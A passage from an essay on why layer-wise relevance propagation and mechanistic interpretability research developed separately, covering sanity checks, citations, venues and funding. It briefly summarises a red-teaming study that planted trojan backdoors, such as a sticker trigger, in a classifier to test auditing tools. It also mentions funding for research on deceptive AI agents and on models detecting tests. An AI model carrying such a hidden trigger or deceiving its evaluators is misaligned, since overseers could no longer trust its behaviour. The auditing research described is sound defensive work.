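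The Berlin groups replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber, Müller, Samek and colleagues, 2022). They objected, among other things, to the usual measure of change, which compares heatmaps before and after randomisation and gives higher scores to methods whose heatmaps are less similar. A method that produced pure noise would score extremely well, because two samples of noise have nothing in common. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they scored so well.

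The other objection is that a partly randomised network still has a lot in common with the original. The lower layers are unchanged, and the random layers above them can't use anything they filter out. Large activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one neuron's activation is ten times another's and both get random weights. If the larger activation makes a positive contribution, the smaller one has only about a 3% chance of making a bigger one. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores, so a faithful heatmap ought to stay similar too.

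They accept the test as a yes-or-no check: if a heatmap doesn't react to randomisation at all, something is wrong with it. But they object to using the size of the reaction to rank methods. I think they are right, because noise can put a method at the top of that ranking even if its heatmaps aren't faithful.

### Rules that ignore the later layers

A more serious criticism of LRP came from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, who worked at Freie Universität Berlin but were not part of the Berlin groups. Their paper *When Explanations Lie* (2019) appeared three months before *Zoom In*. They ran LRP itself, with several of its rules, and explained mathematically why some of those rules fail.

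The problem arises with rules that pass on only positive contributions. Berlin researchers often used such rules for images because the heatmaps are clean. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. To explain the score for "cat", all the relevance starts on the left; for "dog", it starts on the right:

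| layers down | explaining "cat" (left : right) | explaining "dog" (left : right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 : 0 | 0 : 100 |
| 1 | 60 : 40 | 40 : 60 |
| 2 | 52 : 48 | 48 : 52 |
| 5 | 50.02 : 49.98 | 49.98 : 50.02 |

After five layers the two explanations are practically the same, because each step averages the relevances and repeated averaging removes the differences. Sixt and colleagues prove that something similar happens under fairly general conditions when the shares are never negative. In the worst case, the last layer can change only the overall scale of the heatmap, even though that layer determines which class the network chooses.

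Under the basic rule, the difference between the two explanations does not have to shrink, because the shares can be negative. With shares of 120% and −20%, the difference would grow by 40% at each layer.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule produced almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Across 200 images and three networks, they found the same loss of information with the most common rule that includes some negative relevance. The basic rule did not have this problem, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other.

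Berlin researchers had already noticed that some heatmaps barely depended on the class, and in 2019 they recommended using the basic rule for the dense layers near the output and a positive-weighted rule for the convolutional layers below. Sixt and colleagues also tested this combination. On VGG-16, an image classifier with several dense layers, it helped somewhat, because the class could now affect how strongly the heatmap marked each region, though not which details it marked within the region. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the problem remained.

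They also found a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had left the guided backpropagation heatmaps unchanged when early layers were randomized. The main conclusion still held, since the corrected heatmaps did not depend on the last layers.

The later reply by Binder and colleagues doesn't answer this criticism, because their points about noise and skip connections concern the effects of randomising a network. If a method produces the same heatmap for "cat" and "dog" in the same trained network, with no randomisation, it can't explain why the network predicted one rather than the other.

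Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why people did not notice the failure earlier. When a heatmap looks odd, it is easy to blame the network, and most standard test images show only one kind of object, so nobody sees that the heatmap for another class would look the same. They add that the failure may not matter in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local details may be enough to identify the disease, and there is little evidence for a competing diagnosis.

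This may also explain why such methods could still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that they have exposed spurious correlations. It proposes that their heatmaps represent the input information the network used, rather than scoring each input. A heatmap that marks a copyright tag, for example, is useful under either interpretation.

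### Deleting the relevant pixels

The Berlin groups had their own test of faithfulness, which Samek, Binder and others published before the randomisation tests. It replaces regions of an image with something uninformative, one after another, starting with the most relevant, and records how far the model's score falls at each step. If the heatmap marks what the model relies on, the score should fall quickly.

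Binder and colleagues ran a version of this test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the 30 most relevant patches of each with blurred copies. Several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the one from the randomisation tests, and it led them to look for flaws in those tests.

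LRP's basic rule depends properly on the later layers, but it is not the version of LRP that does best when researchers delete pixels. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans and colleagues deleted 9-by-9-pixel patches and found that the basic rule did better than a random order but much worse than PatternAttribution.

I doubt that the deletion test can settle the matter, because guided backpropagation also did well on it. In a photograph of a single dog, a method only has to find the dog, since deleting it will lower the score for "dog" even if the heatmap would have been the same for any other class. A method can therefore pass by marking a region that matters, without explaining why the network preferred one class to another.

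A network's score may also fall just because images with patches missing are unlike those it was trained on. Binder and colleagues used blurring to reduce this effect but concede that the result depends on what replaces the patches. Another group retrained the network on the altered images. According to Sixt and colleagues, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than a random baseline in that experiment.

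Still, the deletion test is an intervention, because it changes the input and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Activation patching applies the same logic inside the network. The Berlin groups therefore relied on more than attractive pictures, and this part of their work should have appealed to people who wanted causal evidence.

### Finding planted trojans

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) came closer to what a safety auditor needs. The researchers planted 12 flaws, called trojans, in an image classifier by tampering with a small part of its training data. For example, adding a smiley sticker to any photograph made the classifier label it a bullfrog about 96% of the time. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could check whether a tool had found it.

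They took 16 attribution methods from Captum, a software library, and applied them to images that already contained a trojan's sticker. They measured how well each heatmap matched the sticker's area. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector. Captum includes LRP, but the paper's main text gives a result only for the methods as a group, so the result isn't evidence against LRP specifically.

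The test also favoured heatmaps, since a real auditor would not know which images to look at. Casper and colleagues therefore tested tools that generate images to reveal what triggers a behaviour. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. One version of feature visualisation, the technique Olah had worked on, was among the least successful tools, while another was among the best. Visualising neurons inside the network helped less than visualising the output neuron. With any single tool, people chose the right answer no more than half the time.

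This does little to show that mechanistic tools are better than heatmaps. Casper and colleagues warn that it is unclear how much failing their benchmark counts against a tool. Their 2023 paper also can't have motivated a split that began in 2020, although it may have confirmed what many safety researchers already believed.

### The same objections to mechanistic tools

If failing a test with random weights is a good reason to abandon a method, the same standard should apply to mechanistic methods. Researchers studying language models had already met this problem with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded by designing better probes and adding baselines.

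Sparse autoencoders ran into a similar difficulty in 2025, when researchers applied them to transformers with random weights and still got features that looked interpretable. An interpretable feature is therefore not, by itself, evidence of something the model has learned, just as Adebayo and colleagues had found for plausible heatmaps seven years earlier. The result does not show that the features found in trained models are meaningless. Even a random transformer passes on information about the words it receives, so a sparse autoencoder can probably recover features that come from the text and not from training. This defence resembles that of Binder and colleagues, whose half-random networks also preserved some of the structure of their input.

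Some people in AI safety judge saliency maps and sparse autoencoders by the same standard. Hendrycks and Hiscott list both among interpretability methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. They mention that Google DeepMind moved away from sparse autoencoders in 2025 after poor results, including a test in which the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. They also describe a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different set of texts.

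They conclude that the whole mechanistic approach deserves less money and attention. Even if one doesn't accept that conclusion, the response to flawed methods has been inconsistent. When probes and sparse autoencoders ran into trouble, many researchers tried to repair them or called for checks by intervention. Kindermans and colleagues had treated LRP the same way in 2017, but most safety researchers seem to have taken the problems of heatmaps as a reason to look elsewhere.

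The different treatment has some justification. In his talk, Olah describes how his team studied neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, then rewrote the whole circuit by hand from their understanding of it. Rebuilding a circuit is a much harder test than deleting pixels, and a heatmap could not pass it because it doesn't contain enough information. But few later results in mechanistic interpretability have had such a thorough check, and sparse autoencoders became popular without one.

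If mechanistic researchers distrusted gradient attribution on principle, its return is harder to explain. By 2023 Neel Nanda was promoting attribution patching, even though it is closely related to LRP's basic rule. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the mechanistic community had by then given up its original aim of distinguishing itself from saliency research.

A defender could reply that attribution patching estimates a definite quantity, the effect of a patch, and that researchers can check the most promising estimates by actually patching. I find this a convincing defence of attribution patching, but it would have worked equally well for LRP. Researchers can also check LRP's relevances by intervention, and *RelP* eventually used LRP in this way.

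### How far the distrust fitted LRP

The distrust was well justified for guided backpropagation, but for LRP it depended on the rule. The basic rule's main problems are noisy heatmaps and dependence on a reference point, which attribution patching also has. For the positive-only rules, the distrust was justified, and the Berlin groups' reply did not answer the strongest objection. Anyone who refused to rely on LRP's cleanest image heatmaps in 2020 was therefore right, though perhaps partly by luck, since the most famous of the critical papers had not tested the positive-only rules.

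Safety researchers could have rejected the heatmaps and still used LRP. The loss of information builds up as relevance travels down through the layers, so it should be worst at the pixels and milder at neurons near the output, and these researchers cared more about neurons than pixels. They could have used relevance in the upper layers, or the basic rule throughout, and checked the results by changing activations. The criticisms gave them reason to choose a rule carefully but little reason to avoid LRP altogether.

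Doubts about faithfulness were also not enough to keep researchers apart. The two 2017 papers criticised LRP, but they were joint work by researchers at Google Brain and TU Berlin, and one of them introduced an improved version of the method.

Distrust of the heatmaps explains quite well how the separation began. It arose early enough, was strong among Olah's colleagues, and led him to choose a name that placed circuits outside the existing field. People who arrived later could accept that boundary without reading any of the tests. Distrust explains much less of what happened after 2023, when safety researchers were using gradient attribution themselves but still made little use of LRP.

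## Separate venues, citations and mutual unfamiliarity

Distrust of heatmaps may explain why the founders of mechanistic interpretability kept their distance from LRP, but many people who joined later had perhaps never heard of it. They read and wrote in venues where nobody mentioned it, while the Berlin groups published in journals and seldom saw those venues. If so, mutual ignorance could have kept the two fields apart for years without any disagreement.

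The two sides demonstrably published in different places. It is harder to show that they didn't know each other's work, and some of the most important researchers did know the other side's work.

### Journals and forums

The Berlin groups mostly published where academic computer scientists usually do. After the 2015 article in *PLOS ONE*, Grégoire Montavon, Müller, Samek and others published a mathematical justification of relevance propagation in *Pattern Recognition* in 2017. A study of classifiers that get the right answer for the wrong reason, such as the copyright tag on the horse pictures, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2019. Two extensions of LRP, one for models that compare two inputs and one for networks that work on graphs, appeared in a journal of the IEEE, an engineering association. Some of the work also appeared at the big machine learning conferences, including AttnLRP,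 a version of LRP for transformers, at ICML in 2024.

On the safety side, the Circuits articles came out in *Distill*, and after the move to Anthropic the researchers published on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The community that grew up around them published even less formally. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people discuss the dangers of AI. Other research circulated in Slack and Discord chats or at invitation-only workshops. Researchers rarely put their findings even on arXiv, the preprint server where most computer scientists look for new work.

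Some people in the community wanted this separation, arguing that publishing interpretability research would help others build more capable AI and so increase the danger. Others wanted more contact with academics, but this took work. Neel Nanda wrote that adapting one of his studies to academic interests and language for a peer-reviewed venue had been "a bunch of effort".

An academic searching a standard database would have found little mechanistic interpretability research. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "interpretable machine learning" and found 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" found only 23 from 2024. They warn that this second search misses a lot, because the database doesn't cover blogs and forums and some researchers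 do this kind of work without using the name. The search also includes unrelated work, since its earliest results date from 2010, ten years before Olah's term appeared in print. The count is therefore a poor estimate of the field's size, though it gives a fair idea of how much an academic could find through a university library.

Publishing outside journals also removes a safeguard. A journal editor might send an attribution paper to a reviewer who knows LRP and would probably ask for a citation. A forum post gets such a reader only by chance. Anthropic's team asks people to comment on drafts of its longer papers, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) thank 35 people for this in *Circuit Tracing*. The list extends beyond the team's own community to several neuroscientists and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the main workshop on interpreting language models, but it doesn't include Müller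 or Samek.

Most of these venues are free to read, so publishing separately mainly made researchers less likely to come across each other's work by accident.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Olah had been publishing in *Distill* since 2017, before the separation, but the forums became important for interpretability mainly after the Circuits articles, when newcomers joined a field that already had a name and an identity. People who believe they are starting a new field have good reason to set up their own venues, so the venues may have been partly a result of the separation, even if they later helped to maintain it. They had begun to overlap again by 2024, when ICML included both the AttnLRP paper and a workshop on mechanistic interpretability.

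### Who cites whom

Reference lists are better evidence of what people knew, even if a missing citation proves little.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and more than a dozen other organisations, none of them a German institution. Although it was written for an academic journal, it cites many sources from outside academic journals. Its several hundred references include more than thirty posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and about twenty pieces from *Distill* and the Transformer Circuits Thread.

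But the list also includes at least seven works that Müller or Samek co-wrote. The oldest is a 2009 paper on explaining individual classifications. The others include the mathematical justification of relevance propagation, the *Nature Communications* study, both LRP extensions from the IEEE journal and a software toolkit for testing explanations. An eighth work, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, is one of the joint papers by researchers at Google Brain and TU Berlin.

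The review cites the extension of LRP to graphs, which is an unlikely starting point for a newcomer to the Berlin literature, so at least one of the 29 authors evidently knew this literature quite well or knew somebody who did. Yet the review does not cite the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. When its introduction describes the attribution methods of that period, it names GradCAM, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, and includes LRP only implicitly, among "many other methods". Some of the attention to the Berlin work was probably critical, since two of the eight works cited are about how heatmaps can mislead.

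Together with what the earlier sections have told of other reference lists, this gives the following picture:

| work | side | what it cites from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* (2020) | safety | a paper on PatternLRP, but not the 2015 LRP paper |
| Sharkey and colleagues (2025) | safety | at least seven Berlin works, but not the 2015 LRP paper |
| Arras and colleagues (2025) | Berlin | work on induction heads and automated circuit discovery |
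| *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) | Berlin | work on attribution patching |

These citations show that at least some researchers knew of the other side's work. However, one of the four works comes from the beginning of the separation and the other three from its end or later, so most people on each side could still not have known what the other was doing during the long stretch in between.

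The 2025 paper by Ameisen and colleagues shows how similar the two sides' calculations could become without any sign of borrowing. They replace parts of a language model with a more readable substitute made of sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and then draw a graph of how the active features led to the model's next word. The strength of the connection from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The strengths of all the connections into a feature add up to its total input.

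LRP's basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the same products.

Ameisen and colleagues credit the core of their procedure to a 2024 paper by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda. They trace one important simplification, holding the attention patterns fixed, to the 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues. Both works come from the mechanistic community, so researchers there could build an attribution method, and explain where it came from, entirely out of their own literature. These citations don't prove that nobody on the team knew LRP. Multiplying activations by weights is the obvious way to split up a sum, and two groups could easily arrive at it independently. For an overview of the field, Ameisen and colleagues refer readers to the review by Sharkey and colleagues, so anyone who followed the references would have reached the Berlin papers in two steps.

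### The same neglect in language research

Besides the Berlin groups, the new field also overlooked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. These researchers had been analysing the insides of neural language models since about 2016. By 2018 they had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, which immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of their main professional association, the ACL. In 2020 the ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability.

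When the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had already looked for the roles of single neurons and attention heads, trained probes on activations, and intervened on models to test what they found. Saphra and Wiegreffe list many ideas that appeared in both groups' work. For example, NLP researchers were using sparse codes in 2018 to make word representations interpretable, five years before Anthropic's results with sparse autoencoders.

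Some NLP researchers were annoyed. In 2023 Belinkov complained on social media that a new paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the neglect of earlier work mainly by where the newcomers came from. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would help. Popular beginners' guides often started the language-model literature in 2021 or 2022, so a careful reader could finish one without learning that an earlier field existed. These guides would also have left out most of the work on LRP, which began in 2015.

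Each side could also misread the other's silence. Mechanistic researchers may have thought that NLP researchers stayed off the forums because they weren't interested, when many didn't know about the discussions there. Something similar could have happened with the researchers in Berlin, who had even less reason to follow a forum about the dangers of AI.

This comparison weakens any explanation that depends on something peculiar to Berlin. Safety researchers also overlooked NLP researchers, who wrote about the same models as they did and often used the same methods. Many of these NLP researchers worked in the United States, most didn't make heatmaps, and European regulators weren't their main audience. So German institutions, image classifiers and the bad reputation of heatmaps can't have been necessary for being overlooked, although any of them could have made the neglect of the Berlin work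 worse.

The neglect of NLP research does seem to have ended sooner. Established NLP researchers spoke at a 2023 conference on mechanistic interpretability at MIT, and BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to discuss the divide on a panel that same year. *RelP*, the first clear case of joint work with the Berlin groups, dates from 2025. The simpler explanation for the two-year difference may be that groups studying the same language models will eventually meet, and the Berlin groups were still known mainly for their work on images. Something particular to Berlin might also account for it.

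The comparison is imperfect, partly because the split with the Berlin group began earlier and in a different subject, computer vision. There, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, the Circuits approach was new, and Olah chose its name to set it apart from heatmaps that he and his colleagues knew well. In language research, the newcomers continued others' work, apparently without knowing it. Neglect that looks the same in both fields may therefore have started as a deliberate break in vision and as an oversight in language.

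The second reason is that this history comes from the side that felt ignored. Saphra and Wiegreffe are NLP researchers, and their evidence for the conflict consists largely of social media posts. They also assign papers to a community by the lead authors' backgrounds and contacts, so their finding of a mainly cultural divide is not very surprising. Still, they discussed the paper with both Olah and Nanda, which makes a badly one-sided account less likely. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give much the same account, but they rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so it isn't independent confirmation.

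Citations in ICML 2020 papers suggest that this kind of neglect can arise without a safety community. Saphra had earlier found that more than three times as many of those papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Machine learning researchers generally treated images as the core of their subject and language as an application. That should have given LRP an advantage over NLP research, because LRP was best known for explaining image classifiers. Anyone working on the interpretability of image models in 2020 could hardly have avoided hearing of it.

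Until 2024 the ACL restricted how authors could share preprints while a paper was under review, which gave researchers used to posting results immediately a reason to submit elsewhere. Nanda accepted that mechanistic researchers had made more effort with general machine learning conferences than with specialised NLP ones. By then they almost certainly knew about NLP interpretability, because its researchers had been complaining to them in public.

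### People who knew both sides

The founders of mechanistic interpretability and the critics of heatmaps had links to Berlin, knew about LRP and chose to do something else, so mutual ignorance cannot fully explain the separation. Olah had discussed one of the joint papers from Google Brain and TU Berlin with its authors, and *Zoom In* cited PatternLRP. Julius Adebayo and Been Kim helped write *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with several Berlin researchers before they co-wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, so they had encountered LRP while working with people from the university where much of it was developed.

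LRP also reached LessWrong, where at least one user worked through its rules in detail, starting from a Berlin paper on how to evaluate heatmaps. The user divided each neuron's relevance by its activation and found that, in a network of ReLUs, the result differs from the gradient only in how it treats biases. To handle the biases, the user suggested turning each one into the weight on an extra input that is always 1, so that it gets a relevance of its own.

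Shrikumar and colleagues had proved nearly the same equivalence in 2016. The post's author discovered a later paper of theirs only afterwards, and remarked that it was even closer to the post's ideas than the paper the post had started from. Someone could therefore know LRP well enough to derive a theorem about it without knowing that the theorem already existed.

The author also tried to use LRP in training. The plan was to mark the animal in pictures of dogs and wolves, then train the classifier so that the relevance fell on the animal instead of, say, the snow behind it. The approach failed in a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, because the network learned to score well on the relevance measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage.

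A reader who learned about LRP from this post and understood the explanation correctly would still have had little reason to choose it over gradients. The post describes LRP as close to the gradient but numerically less stable, which is fair for the basic rule. But it sets aside the other option in the Berlin paper, and for a reader interested in more than the basic rule, the choice among different rules is much of what LRP offers.

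At least one researcher seems to have moved from relevance propagation to safety work. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski was first author of a 2019 paper with Müller showing that heatmaps can be manipulated. The same name is on the 2024 paper for the WMDP benchmark, which tests whether language models have knowledge that could help someone build weapons and whether that knowledge can be removed. If this is the same person, as seems likely, a researcher trained in the Berlin tradition was working on a safety project a year before *RelP*. But WMDP isn't an interpretability project, and someone who changes fields doesn't necessarily bring the old methods along.

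One case like this can't show how common such moves were, but it suggests that a person who moves into safety research and takes up a new problem may leave LRP behind. A joint project on interpretability, by contrast, gives people who know the method a reason to use it, and *RelP* was such a project. Before it, Nanda had promoted attribution patching for two years without LRP. Once he was working with people from Berlin, LRP became part of the procedure. This is what one would expect if researchers had lacked practical knowledge of the rules, which is hard to get from a citation.

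### Knowing a method and passing over it

Safety-motivated researchers seem to have differed in how familiar they were with LRP. Olah and his colleagues knew about it but passed over it. Many who joined after 2021, including those who came from outside machine learning through the training programme MATS, probably knew little or nothing about it. Others had heard of LRP but thought of it as just another way to make heatmaps. Many people in the community seem to have been in this last group, since the review by Sharkey and colleagues cites the theory behind LRP but doesn't name LRP when describing the attribution methods of the period.

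Unfamiliarity explains the newcomers' missing citations and missed meetings well, but it explains almost nothing about the founders'. It also doesn't explain why the newcomers were content with a literature that began so recently. The founders' choices help explain that, because they had distinguished their work from the rest of interpretability and the guides passed on that distinction.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda's 2022 guide gave no strict technical definition of mechanistic interpretability. Instead, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture, research taste and standards of evidence. Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique, which used it to find and edit facts stored in a language model. A beginner who learned the field's boundaries this way could have come across LRP, understood that it assigned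 credit to neurons inside a network, and still thought it belonged to a different subject.

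## European public money and philanthropic safety money

Newcomers learned the boundaries of mechanistic interpretability from guides and mentors, but somebody also had to pay them while they learned. The money might therefore explain the separation:

- German and EU funders paid for explanations that users and regulators could trust.
- Philanthropists worried about catastrophic AI paid for research that might prevent a catastrophe.
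- Each kind of money trained its own people, who learned their own side's methods.
- So the two groups stayed apart.

The third step is the strongest. The first two describe the funders too narrowly, and the best-documented philanthropic grants for interpretability came after the separation had begun.

### What governments paid for

Governments outside Europe also paid for explanations aimed at users. In 2015 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme. According to Fraunhofer HHI, the goal was to help users understand AI systems better, trust them more and control them more effectively. European funders are said to have wanted very similar things. If public money of this kind separated people from safety research, it should have done so in America too, and geography would explain little of the separation.

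The argument also assumes that public money tied the Berlin groups to applications. This has some support at Fraunhofer HHI, which says it develops practical solutions for fields such as medicine, agriculture and disaster control.

At BIFOLD, by contrast, public money has supported ordinary mechanistic interpretability. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues thank Germany's Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space for supporting the institute. The paper looks for the parts of language models that pick the right name or verb ending, and doesn't explain anything to users or regulators. The acknowledgement doesn't state the amount or what the ministry asked for, and researchers may have felt less free in 2020 than in 2025. But at least by 2025, a ministry grant allowed the kind of work that, according to the argument, philanthropists funded.

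Since then, European public money has gone directly to safety research. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the British government's institute chose the 60 teams, which work in eight countries, from more than 800 applications. These awards came too late to explain anything about 2020, but they suggest that the earlier division between governments and philanthropists was more a matter of timing than of principle.

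### Company salaries came before the grants

OpenAI paid the researchers who started the Circuits work, and Anthropic later paid several of them, so they didn't need grants. *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, about 19 months before the first large philanthropic call for this kind of research. The call therefore can't explain why these researchers passed over LRP.

Company money may also have mattered because grant applicants usually have to convince reviewers that they know the earlier literature, and a salaried team doesn't. But the founders already knew about LRP, so a reviewer could at most have made them explain why they weren't using it.

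The company researchers later influenced the grants. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, issued the call. In November 2025 it announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published the part of the call about understanding networks, *Interpretability*, and explained that Chris Olah had written it. Olah, who had named the field partly to set it apart from heatmaps, also wrote the criteria for funding outsiders to join it.

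Olah also considered future funding, suggesting that society might become much more willing to invest in reverse engineering if someone completely understood one serious network. At the time, InceptionV1 came closest, with about 30% of its neurons understood.

### Whether LRP fitted the 2021 call

Interpretability was one of the call's four topics. Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million per project over at most two years, and anyone could apply, whether from a university, a company or independently. Applicants had to send a two-to-five-page description explaining, among other things, how the project would help avoid certain training failures or otherwise reduce the risk of power-seeking AI taking control from humanity.

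That requirement might have put off a group whose usual examples were horse pictures and medical scans. It was only a small part of the application, though, and Open Philanthropy advised applicants to spend most of their pages on the research itself. A Berlin group could have written the required paragraph, but its members might not have wanted to, since many academics in 2021 thought such dangers far-fetched.

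Olah's technical criteria were the bigger obstacle. Research had to turn a network's parameters into algorithms that people can understand, and the method needed a plausible path to a full understanding of the network. Heatmaps don't offer that path. For example, a good theory of InceptionV1's car detector should explain why its weights from the wheel detector are positive only at the bottom of its field of view. LRP can show that the wheel detector contributed to the score for one photograph, but it doesn't explain the weights. Applying it to a thousand photographs would give a thousand sets of relevances that somebody would still have to turn into a theory.

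LRP met two other criteria. Methods had to work on standard networks and could not assume in advance what the network computes. The Berlin groups' usual subject matter was also acceptable, since Olah named an ImageNet classifier as one of the networks worth understanding completely.

There was also an obvious opportunity to combine the two approaches. Olah considered scale the main weakness of the circuits approach, because the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters and language models were many orders of magnitude larger. He wanted ways to isolate the parts of a network that matter for a given safety question, so that auditors could concentrate on those. A proposal to use relevance to choose which neurons to reverse-engineer would have been a reasonable response, but it would have required someone who knew LRP and also understood what circuits researchers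 would do with the chosen neurons.

Some of the audits Olah had in mind would have interested European funders as well. He used bias as a stand-in for a wider class of safety problems, so a regulator concerned with discrimination and a philanthropist concerned with catastrophe could both have paid for such an audit. An auditor might find, for instance, that a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor". Researchers had already found neurons related to religion, disability and pregnancy in CLIP.

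### What changed in 2025

Open Philanthropy's next major call for technical safety research was larger and less closely tied to one research programme. The *Request for Proposals* (2025) described 21 research areas, and applicants began with a 300-word statement.

| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| money | $15.7 million awarded | about $40 million planned |
| usual size of a grant | up to $1 million | $50,000 to $5 million |
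| applicants | anyone | anyone, including people new to safety |
| interpretability | reverse engineering, "in a similar vein to Circuits" or otherwise | several areas, from monitoring activations to building benchmarks |
| models | any standard network | language models, or results that should carry over to them |

The summary of the 21 areas mentions neither heatmaps nor relevance propagation, but one of the areas Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund was the use of a model's internals for practical tasks. The detailed guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), suggests trying to explain why some jailbreaks work better than others by finding which features do most to cause a model's refusals. LRP is designed to answer such questions about what contributed to an output. Applicants had to compare their method with the best ones that don't look inside the model, and they could have tested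 LRP this way like any other tool.

The requirement to study language models would have been a problem for a group that worked only on images, but less so for the Berlin groups, who had adapted LRP to transformers by then. Another condition capped indirect costs, which cover an institution's general expenses, at 10% of direct costs. This could put off any large university or institute, in America as much as in Germany, but Open Philanthropy was willing to explore paying some grants as gifts to get round the cap.

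Open Philanthropy also tried to steer the field in its 2025 call. In the section on finding features, it asked for work beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied approach, and required applicants to name the limitation they were tackling. If a funder can steer researchers away from a popular method this way, it could presumably also have steered them towards a neglected one such as LRP.

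### Who received the money

Neither call excluded Europeans, and the 2021 call did not rule out heatmap researchers. But of the 23 researchers Open Philanthropy names as recipients from the 2021 call, 22 worked at institutions in the United States or Canada, including all five funded under interpretability. The exception was David Krueger at Cambridge, whose grant was for work on truthful AI.

No Berlin researcher is on the list, but this is weak evidence that any were rejected. The list is incomplete and leaves out unsuccessful applicants, so perhaps nobody in Berlin applied. The call appeared on the Alignment Forum, which few people in Berlin had any reason to read.

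Open Philanthropy did fund researchers elsewhere in Germany. It gave the University of Tübingen $590,000 for work by Wieland Brendel and $300,000 for work by Matthias Hein, and another grant provided $575,000 for research led by Matthias Bethge. The total for that one university was almost $1.5 million. The money was for research on robustness, which in Bethge's and Hein's cases meant making networks harder to fool with manipulated inputs. Müller had worked on the related problem of how to stop people from manipulating heatmaps, so the Berlin groups were fairly close to a subject that safety philanthropists already supported.

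The University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026) announces that Thilo Hagendorff has received money from the American funders Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences to study deceptive AI agents and whether models notice that someone is testing them. Schmidt Sciences also opened a worldwide call for interpretability research that year. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million for new ways of detecting and reducing deception in models.

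Having worked on heatmaps didn't rule researchers out for safety funding either. In January 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Harvard $1 million over two years for research led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. Both had helped invent SmoothGrad, which makes heatmaps less noisy by averaging them over many slightly altered copies of an image. The grant wasn't for heatmaps.

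Not all the interpretability money went to circuits, either. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* records $230,000 for a company developing methods that do not depend on the type of model. Such methods are further from reverse engineering than LRP is, because LRP works through the network's own layers and weights.

The grants suggest that funders favored work they already knew, but there is little sign that they shut anyone out. Open Philanthropy says its 2025 list of areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Evaluators who had never used LRP would be unlikely to list it, even if they had nothing against it.

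### Paying for newcomers

A training programme can influence a field for longer than a research grant, because participants take the methods they learn into later jobs. The most important one here is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which offers talks, workshops and research mentoring, and introduces participants to the safety researchers in Berkeley. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that since 2021 it has been a key point of entry to interpretability for people from outside machine learning.

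Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a grant of $23,648,000 over two years from Open Philanthropy in May 2025. The site copies this from the funder's description but marks the entry as having failed its source check, so the figure needs some caution. If it is right, the grant was far bigger than the usual grant for interpretability research. For comparison, these went to academic or independent researchers:

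- $743,500 to Stanford for work led by Christopher Potts, as Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* records
- $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger, from Open Philanthropy
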